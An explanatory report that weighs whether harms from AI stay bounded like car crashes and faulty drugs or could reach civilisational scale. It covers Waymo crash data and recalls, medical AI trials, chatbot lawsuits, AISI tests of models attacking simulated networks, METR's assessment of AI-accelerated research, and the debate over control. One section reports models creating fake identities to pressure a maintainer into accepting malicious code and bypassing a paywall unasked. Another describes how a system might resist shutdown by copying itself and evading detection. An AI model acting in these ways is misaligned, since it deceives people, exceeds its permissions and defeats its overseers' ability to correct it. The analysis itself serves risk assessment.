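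All these schemes put a car crash at the mild end, but they treat the ozone layer differently. Bostrom calls its thinning endurable, which is a judgement about how bad the result would be. Under Taleb and colleagues' test, the gases that thin it would count as systemic early on, because the atmosphere carries them everywhere. Avin and colleagues also consider whether governments would act in time. Bostrom's categories show most clearly what is at stake, but using them requires already knowing how far a hazard can go. The other schemes are more useful for a new technology because they are based on mechanisms that people can examine before a disaster.

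Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, put the last part of the chain into numbers. Humanity can prevent a catastrophe, respond before it becomes global, or survive and rebuild afterwards. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances that each defence fails:

chance of extinction = chance that prevention fails × chance that the response then fails × chance that nobody recovers

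If each chance is 10%, the result is 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of them halves the total.

They also describe three ways a catastrophe can get past the response. It may be global from the start, like a large asteroid impact. It may cascade through many small steps, like an epidemic. Or it may jump from small to enormous in very few steps, which they call leverage. In a nuclear war, for example, a handful of people can set a whole chain of command in motion.

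### Objections to the argument from ruin

Taleb and colleagues take the mathematics of ruin further than the other researchers. They say society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable", because repeated exposure makes it so. They also argue that ruin is permanent, so it counts as infinite harm. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

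Repeated exposure leads to near-certain ruin only if the risk stays high enough. If a 1% yearly risk halved every year, the total chance of ruin would stay below 2% however long the exposure lasted. The calculation supports reducing a risk quickly as well as refusing to run it.

A worse problem with the argument from infinite harm is that it leads to the same conclusion whether the chance of ruin is one in ten or one in a trillion. *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a critical blog post, supports running a hypothetical experiment that could give the world cheap, clean fusion power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth.

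No one can reduce the risk of ruin to zero. Bostrom makes a related argument against the maximin rule, which recommends the action with the best worst case. Since humanity could go extinct whatever anyone does, every action has the same worst case, and the rule would imply that people should enjoy the present as if they had no future. He suggests choosing the action most likely to avoid an existential catastrophe, as a rule of thumb rather than an absolute principle. This approach still gives ruin special importance but lets people compare small and large risks.

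Refusing a technology can also be dangerous. According to the blog post, Taleb and colleagues ignore the risks of feeding seven billion people without genetically modified crops. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sees a similar difficulty with energy, where climate change is itself a catastrophic risk and regulators have to work out which choice is the precautionary one. *Precautions & nature* calls the strongest forms of the precautionary principle incoherent. Taleb and colleagues reply that people can reduce hunger by better-understood means, and they compare the famine argument to urging the poor to play Russian roulette for money. That may be a fair answer about crops, but it wouldn't help where every option carries some risk of ruin.

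Many defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs to avoid such extreme conclusions. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) proves that, given some technical assumptions, this causes its own problems. Suppose a rule ignores any increase in catastrophic risk that is small enough. A government could accept one tiny increase after another, each in exchange for a benefit, until the total increase was so large that the rule required it to return to the starting point. Its preferences would then be circular. Suppose instead that the rule ignores any catastrophic risk below a fixed threshold. Several policies might each fall below the threshold but together exceed it, so the government would have to assess all its present and future actions together, which is impossible.

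Biologists have objected to the example of genetically modified crops rather than to the mathematics. Taleb and colleagues say that modified genes can spread uncontrollably through nature and that growing one crop everywhere puts the whole food supply at risk. In a blog post, the Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, says this scenario ignores biological constraints. It adds that even invasive species, which it considers far more dangerous, damage ecosystems without destroying them. Taleb and colleagues answer that one needn't be a carpenter to calculate the odds at roulette. However, those odds depend on which numbers are on the wheel. Similarly, the mathematics of ruin applies only if a modified crop could cause global ruin, which is a question about biology.

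### A checklist

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about a hazard.

- Common cause: could one defect or trigger make a great many units fail together?
- Self-spread: does each failure cause more than one further failure, on average?
- An adversary that adapts: is someone trying to get around the safeguards? A fatigue crack grows in the same way wherever inspectors look, but an attacker who learns where they look can strike somewhere else. The probabilities in the earlier formulas then change in response to the defence.
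- Irreversibility: would the loss be permanent for society as a whole? Every death is permanent, but a society can recover from many deaths.
- Damage to the ability to respond: would the event disable the people, equipment or institutions needed to stop it? Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

The number of people one event can reach depends partly on whether failures share a common cause and whether the hazard can spread by itself. The other three features determine whether people can still learn from a failure and correct it, as they did after the Comet airliner crashes. A hazard can have one of these features and remain bounded, so which features it combines matters more than how many it has. The safety record of aircraft can't show whether AI has these features, so that has to be judged from evidence about AI.

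### Six test cases

| Hazard | Common cause | Self-spread | Adapting adversary | Irreversible for society | Damages the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to a car fleet | Yes | No | Only in an attack | No | Slightly |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ozone-depleting gases | Yes | No | No | Slow to reverse | No |
| Reactor accident | Within a plant | No | Usually not | Locally, for decades | Locally |
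| Nuclear war | Yes | Through retaliation | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Engineered pathogen | Yes | Yes, if R is above 1 | If released deliberately | Possibly | Yes |

Shared software could let a single fault kill far more people than any ordinary car crash, but the hazard remains bounded. Suppose a manufacturer sends the same update to five million cars, and a fault in it disables all their brakes at the same minute. If one car in ten is on the road, half a million drivers lose their brakes. If one in a hundred of those cars kills one person, 5,000 people die, as many as die on American roads in about seven weeks. But the death toll can't exceed the number of people in and around the cars, the fault doesn't spread to other makes, and the company can withdraw the update.

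Leaded petrol reached far more people. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s to stop engines knocking, and Algeria became the last country to end its sale for cars in 2021. Lead damages children's developing brains, sometimes permanently, and the exhaust exposed people who had never owned a car. Despite this wide exposure, leaded petrol did not threaten civilisation, because the harm to each person was usually small and governments could ban the additive at any time. Companies that sold it disputed the evidence for decades, but lead has no ability to resist a ban.

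Ozone-depleting gases came from everyday products such as refrigerators and spray cans. Wherever people released them, they drifted into the upper atmosphere and destroyed ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. Because the gases last for decades, scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until the 2060s. Here too, people were still able to respond, but nothing about the gases themselves would have stopped the damage from growing if governments had failed to agree.

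One event can make several reactors at the same plant fail. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded backup equipment, and three reactors melted down. The accident made nearby land uninhabitable for years, but it didn't cause reactors elsewhere to melt down. Taleb and colleagues consider the risks of nuclear power local enough for cost-benefit analysis, provided that countries use it in small quantities. Bostrom sees no chance that reactors used for peaceful purposes could destroy the whole planet.

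Nuclear weapons use the same physics but raise concerns under every heading of the checklist. One false alarm could lead a country to launch many missiles, and each attack could provoke another. Each side plans to overcome the other's defences. The explosions would kill doctors and officials and destroy the communications that people need to organise help. Smoke could also block sunlight and ruin harvests, as asteroid dust would. Bostrom isn't certain that an all-out nuclear war would end humanity, but he counts it as an existential risk because nobody can be sure it wouldn't.

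An engineered pathogen can spread from person to person, and its maker may intend harm. The maker could choose a long incubation period so that infected people would travel before anybody noticed the outbreak. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. Mousepox doesn't affect humans, but a comparable human disease would disable hospitals as it spread, and nobody could recall it the way Merck recalled Vioxx. To cause extinction, it would also have to reach submarine crews and isolated peoples, though it could threaten civilisation without reaching them.

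### Where the line blurs

A hazard can come closer to threatening civilisation as its scale grows. If ambulances, fire engines and power stations all depended on the software that disabled the cars, the same fault would also hinder the rescue. Taleb and colleagues would accept nuclear energy in small quantities but apply the precautionary principle to large ones. Bostrom says that a limited nuclear war, for instance between India and Pakistan, would not be an existential risk. It could still kill enough people to count as a civilisational risk, depending on how many people make up "a large part of humanity".

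When harm spreads from case to case, a small difference in R, the average number of new cases each case causes, can determine whether it stays bounded. At an R of 0.9, the average outbreak is ten cases, while at 1.1 the disease may spread around the world. Arinaminpathy and McLean note that R can rise when people's patterns of contact change, even if the pathogen does not. The same pathogen could therefore stay bounded among isolated villages but become dangerous once air travel connects them.

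Irreversibility is hard to judge in advance. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably rebuild eventually, even after a complete collapse, unless something specific prevented it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the likelihood of a permanent loss an open and important question. History offers little evidence, because no global civilisation has ever collapsed.

Hazards that are bounded separately can also combine. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues argue in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* that much of the risk of global catastrophe comes from hazards and weaknesses that interact within the world's connected systems. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a small example. In the deadliest aircraft accident in history, two planes collided on a runway. The airport was congested because a terrorist attack at another airport had forced many flights to divert, so controllers could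 not use the separate taxi routes that would have kept the planes apart.

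## Which AI harms resemble car crashes and faulty drugs?

AI harms most closely resemble car crashes and faulty drugs when the AI is part of a vehicle, a medical service or a consumer product. For example, a driverless taxi can hit a pedestrian, and prescribing software can choose the wrong drug. Regulators, doctors and courts have mostly approached such harms with existing methods.

### Self-driving cars

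The best evidence on self-driving cars concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. It is a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers.

Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial incidents to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, including one in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers often don't report such incidents. To make the two comparable, the researchers read accounts of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. About 22% met or might have met that test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

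Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was slightly higher than the human rate.

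Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more miles and counts injuries differently.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021–2024 | Through June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% lower | 82% lower |

The percentage reductions are similar, but the crash rates behind them differ widely. Waymo counts crashes in which anyone alleged even a minor injury. It also raises the human rate to account for unreported injury crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the IIHS researchers' human rate of 1.49 gives a reduction of only 55%. That comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because the first rate includes minor injuries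 that the second leaves out.

Critics can object that the average for human drivers includes drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, so a self-driving car could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that the average shows how its taxis change the existing level of danger, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

The comparison is also difficult because 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty when they crashed, so nobody inside could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes from every company that reports to NHTSA and estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Empty cars weaken the injury figures more than the crash figures. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in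 any vehicle.

Waymo and the human drivers also drove on different roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Neither set of figures includes freeways. But the San Francisco comparison may have made Waymo look worse than it was, because the human figures cover a wide region that includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city, where crashes are more common.

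Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo drove 50 million miles without one, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of doing the same. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare death rates.

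These figures apply only to Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage data, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Two competitors, Uber and Cruise, shut down their programmes after notorious crashes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

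### Correcting a whole fleet

Waymo's cars share their software, so the company can correct a fault in all of them remotely. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after the cars had hit gates and chains, among other things. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records 16 collisions with such barriers, none of which injured anyone. Waymo had already begun work on the problem, and by 26 December 2024 it had updated all 1,212 affected cars. It declared a formal recall in May 2025, after the updates were complete. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing that recall and an earlier one, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

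Waymo's cars have had more difficulty with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, since children may be crossing. Waymo's software included a feature to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. This feature caused no known trouble with stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software calculated that they were blocking the bus.

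Waymo noticed the first such event on 22 September, days after most of the fleet had received the release. Its engineers traced the cause in October, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which had the defect. Police had issued 12 citations, but there had been no collisions.

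The violations continued. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin from January 2026, two months after the correction. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the update was complete. Similarly, the Comet airliner returned to service in 1954 in the mistaken belief that it had been fixed, but that mistake led to 21 deaths.

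Waymo was more cautious about a later fault, in which its cars mishandled construction zones on freeways. It restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA (2026).

### Medicine

Doctors have tested AI in breast screening much as they would test a drug. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. The women were randomly assigned to have their scans read either by radiologists with help from AI or by two radiologists without it, so a difference in results is unlikely to come from one group being healthier to begin with.

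Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the group without AI, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, AI also cut their reading workload by 44%. The trial then counted cancers found between screenings, where the harm from a missed tumour would appear. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that AI helps radiologists find cancers, but weaker evidence that it spares women a later diagnosis.

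On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the state's controls. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the software's decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on. The software can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

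The stages resemble those of drug testing, in which a few people take a new medicine under close monitoring before many take it with less. Both can miss rare harms. If the software made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance that it made none with the first 500. The short list limits the damage from mistakes that the reviewers miss, since an acne cream is unlikely to do as much harm as a heart drug.

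### Chatbots

Lawsuits against chatbot companies use consumer product law. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) also counts more than a dozen private suits. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

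In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In an early ruling in this area, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

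The distinction matters because a chatbot does harm through words. A snail in a bottle of ginger beer is plainly a product defect, but a sentence that encourages a delusion could be a design fault or expression. Causation is also hard to prove, as it was with Vioxx, because people in despair killed themselves before chatbots existed. But unlike Vioxx patients, a family may have a written record of what the chatbot told the person who died.

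### What these cases share

Each of these cases has an identifiable user or patient, and someone can investigate whether the product caused a particular injury. The seller can also count the people or vehicles exposed and change the product. Waymo, for example, owns every affected car and knows which software each one is running.

These features limit the harms. A defect in Waymo's software can injure only the people in or near its cars, and the company can take the cars off the road. A chatbot may have far more users, so even a small fault can injure many of them. If an update gave each of 100 million users an extra one-in-100,000 chance of serious harm, it would seriously harm about 1,000 people. That would resemble the Vioxx disaster, and withdrawing the update would stop it.

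Tracing harm depends heavily on records that the seller holds. Companies write the crash accounts that researchers use, and often redact parts of them. Jang had a language model read these accounts. Separate data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these. It tended to follow the company's framing of events. NHTSA penalised Cruise through a consent order for failing to report its pedestrian crash fully.

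### Where the comparison strains

A carmaker usually installs a bad part one car at a time, over months of production. Waymo's August 2025 release put the same fault into its whole fleet within weeks, which made a common-cause failure possible. The company could send out a fix just as fast, but only after someone noticed the problem.

Frequent updates also make a safety record harder to interpret. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software, and the company explains that dividing them by version would leave too few miles for firm conclusions about each. The record shows the service's average performance but is weak evidence about an update released last week. The school-bus fault caused no known collisions before the November correction, so even a perfect count of crashes would not have revealed it. The citations and the company's own monitoring did, because they captured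 events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

The variety of uses for frontier models is a greater difficulty. The Swedish trial could measure success because the radiologists had one task, and Utah's regulators could restrict the prescriber to a list of creams. Waymo chooses which roads its cars drive on. None of these systems is a frontier model, so their good results support the forecast claim mainly for AI with a narrow task.

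ChatGPT has no such list of permitted tasks. The same product may help one person with a tax form and answer another's question about chest pain. A trial of its medical advice would reveal little about how it responds to a suicidal teenager. A change that made it more agreeable in ordinary conversation could also make it more dangerous to someone with delusions. Merck could end the harm from Vioxx by withdrawing a drug that people took for pain, but OpenAI would have to correct one kind of conversation without making many others worse, or withdraw the whole product.

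## Could harm from AI exceed those bounds?

Many researchers think later AI systems could escape the limits that keep driverless taxis, prescribing software and chatbots bounded. Their argument has five premises:

- Copies of a few frontier models serve more than a billion people, so one fault can affect a great many of them together.
- Frontier models can help people who want to do harm.
- AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, pursue goals and find ways around obstacles.
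- AI speeds up the making of better AI, which leaves people less time to find and correct mistakes.
- If a system could resist correction, its failure would be irreversible.

If all five are true, AI has most of the features that separate a nuclear war or an engineered pathogen from a car crash: a common cause, an adversary that adapts, irreversible harm, and damage to the ability to respond.

An argument that depends on many premises is usually weak. If five independent premises each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%, though even that would be an alarming chance of a civilisational catastrophe. But these premises aren't independent, because more capable models would make most of them more likely at once. Some routes to catastrophe also don't need all five. An attacker could cause a catastrophe with a model that followed every instruction,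 and loss of control doesn't require an attacker.

### One model, many copies

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A prompt that gets one copy to ignore its safeguards will probably work on the others, and any defect that the testers missed is in every copy.

A hazard can reach many people without threatening civilisation, as leaded petrol did. People ask a chatbot different things at different times, so a defect shared by all its copies would appear in some conversations before others, and the company could then withdraw the model.

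The risk is greater when copies of a model can act as well as talk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt that AI will cause a civilisational catastrophe, give an example in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Columbia, 2025). If one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour might destroy data on a catastrophic scale. Narayanan and Kapoor see such a concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident itself, and want to prevent it through decentralisation.

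### Help for attackers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well frontier models can attack simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test. Zero Energy is a simulated network of a made-up company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, and spent five months designing, building and securing the network. In earlier tests AISI had left a weak route for the model to find, but here the model had to find its own way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. An earlier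 OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the median cost per success at only $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

The models also had several advantages that a real attacker might lack. AISI ran them without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. The models had no login details, but a configuration error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started like an intruder who already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

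GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing as well. Still, AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of what these models can do.

The test is most useful for estimating how many attacks might become possible. If a real attack cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 of them. AISI did not test whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. It also did not measure R, which for computer attacks is the average number of further networks an attacker could reach from each compromised one. Without R, the test cannot show whether such an attack would stay inside one company or spread.

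Real systems have proved harder. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the most difficult, "elite" challenges.

OpenAI has restricted the most permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users. Such restrictions work only for models that a company runs itself, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In AISI's 2025 cyber tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. AISI has since measured smaller gaps, though it warns that open models may not match the most recent jumps in capability.

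Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses before attackers do. AISI reports that its own staff did this in a two-week exercise, using frontier models to search a test version of its research platform. They found and fixed several faults, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. But many organisations have old equipment and no security staff, so they will be slower to fix faults. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

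Biological misuse matters more to the scale claim, because a pathogen can keep spreading without further help from the attacker. It is also harder to test, because a biological version of Zero Energy, if it succeeded, would produce a dangerous pathogen. Testers have to examine parts of the work, such as whether a model can answer a virologist's questions, and infer the rest. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. This precaution does not show that the model could have provided such help. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to concentrate on screening purchases, since a supplier can refuse an order whether or not the buyer used AI.

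### Agents that find ways around obstacles

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions two incidents, both acknowledged by Anthropic, in which the company's models got around an obstacle by improper means. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer (a person who decides which changes to accept into a shared program) to approve malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In the other incident, Claude was working on an internal statistics project and, without being asked to, bypassed a paywall to get vote counts from the state of Georgia.

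The two incidents show that a model can take improper steps while working on an ordinary task or a test. An agent can therefore get around safeguards much as a human attacker does, though neither incident shows that a model had hostile aims of its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a dangerous agent that takes instructions too literally would never gain much power. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably, so such an agent should fail early.

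The fake identities partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because a test revealed the behaviour. But the maintainer was a real person outside the test, so the test did not fully contain the model. Early screening would also fail if a model behaved well only until it had enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect developers to detect it by using other AI systems and examining the models' internal workings. That depends on detection improving as fast as the models do.

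### AI that speeds up AI research

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index of many benchmarks, or standard tests, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other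 developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power developers use to train models does not explain the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself.

AI must be helping researchers far more than twofold to double the pace of progress, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She treats progress as the combined result of more training compute and better algorithms:

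growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth from better algorithms

Suppose the two used to contribute equally. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the contribution from algorithms has to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, which her simple model treats as equally important:

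algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour if researchers get no extra computing power for experiments. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

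Cotra worries that the speed-up could compound as better models make researchers even faster. She says a simple extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. But in her model, even a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress, because computing power still limits experiments.

Anthropic said that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output if the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

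Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Publicly released models alone make a weaker case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that their record could be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace, but thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Faster progress can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

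Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when the company observes that AI has roughly doubled progress, or expects that it will. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. METR had already suggested in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July might have crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that they posed little catastrophic risk.

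METR's assessment measures how fast models improve, not how much harm they could do. Speed still matters to the possible scale of harm because faults take time to correct. Merck sold Vioxx for more than five years before withdrawing it. If companies replace their models every few months and each generation is much more capable than the last, a fault that appears slowly could persist through many generations before anyone traces it.

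### A system that resists correction

Harm from AI might still be bounded if people could switch the system off. An irreversible loss of control would require a system to keep running against its developers' wishes. It might do this by copying itself to computers they did not control, obtaining money and computing power, and avoiding detection. Zero Energy shows that some models can break into a network without human help, but not that one could keep running there while people were trying to remove it. The claim that an AI system could resist being shut down is therefore a forecast about later systems.

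Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an AI system causes a catastrophe by acting against its developer's or user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which.

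However, the asteroid shows why governments should not ignore a speculative risk. Astronomers kept measuring because a 2% chance of impact was too high to dismiss. An asteroid's orbit doesn't depend on what people expect, but the risk from AI depends partly on how developers choose to build future systems and how much control they give them. Research may therefore reveal a danger in one design without showing whether the next is safe.

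### The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed version of the forecast claim. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. They call AI a normal technology but don't think it is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Much of their case depends on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. AI methods may improve suddenly, but they think most benefits and risks come from deployment, which happens slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little difference to productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5%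 to 3.5% of working hours.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool that the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was useless for giving an early warning. Safety precautions also slow development. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of road testing had to be limited.

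Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that great intelligence would automatically bring great power. They argue that people are powerful because of their tools, and that AI is one more tool. They expect AI to far surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks. They predict that it will not be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading someone to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, an AI system could not easily escape human control by persuading people to let it.

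Narayanan and Kapoor would keep control of AI in much the way engineers control other complex systems. An operator can give an AI system access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible, and install a cut-off that stops it when it crosses a set limit. These methods do not depend on perfect alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developers and users intend. They also do not require a person to approve every action, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would either lose the benefits of automation or lead the person to approve actions without really checking them.

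In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that training a model to refuse harmful requests can prevent misuse, because harm often depends on facts the model lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, may have no way to tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. They argue that the main defences should therefore be email filters, secure browsers and better-protected infrastructure.

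"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to cope with surprises, partly by preventing power and resources from concentrating in a few hands. It rejects nonproliferation, the attempt to stop powerful models from spreading, because that would concentrate control in a few companies. The paper acknowledges that its policy could backfire. Although wide access to powerful models would help to govern a normal technology, it could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if one were possible.

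Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to become safe in the way that transport did, and others to resemble social media. When a car or an aircraft crashes, people can usually tell whether the product was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. The harm from social media is so hard to trace that researchers still disagree about it, and regulators have been slow to act.

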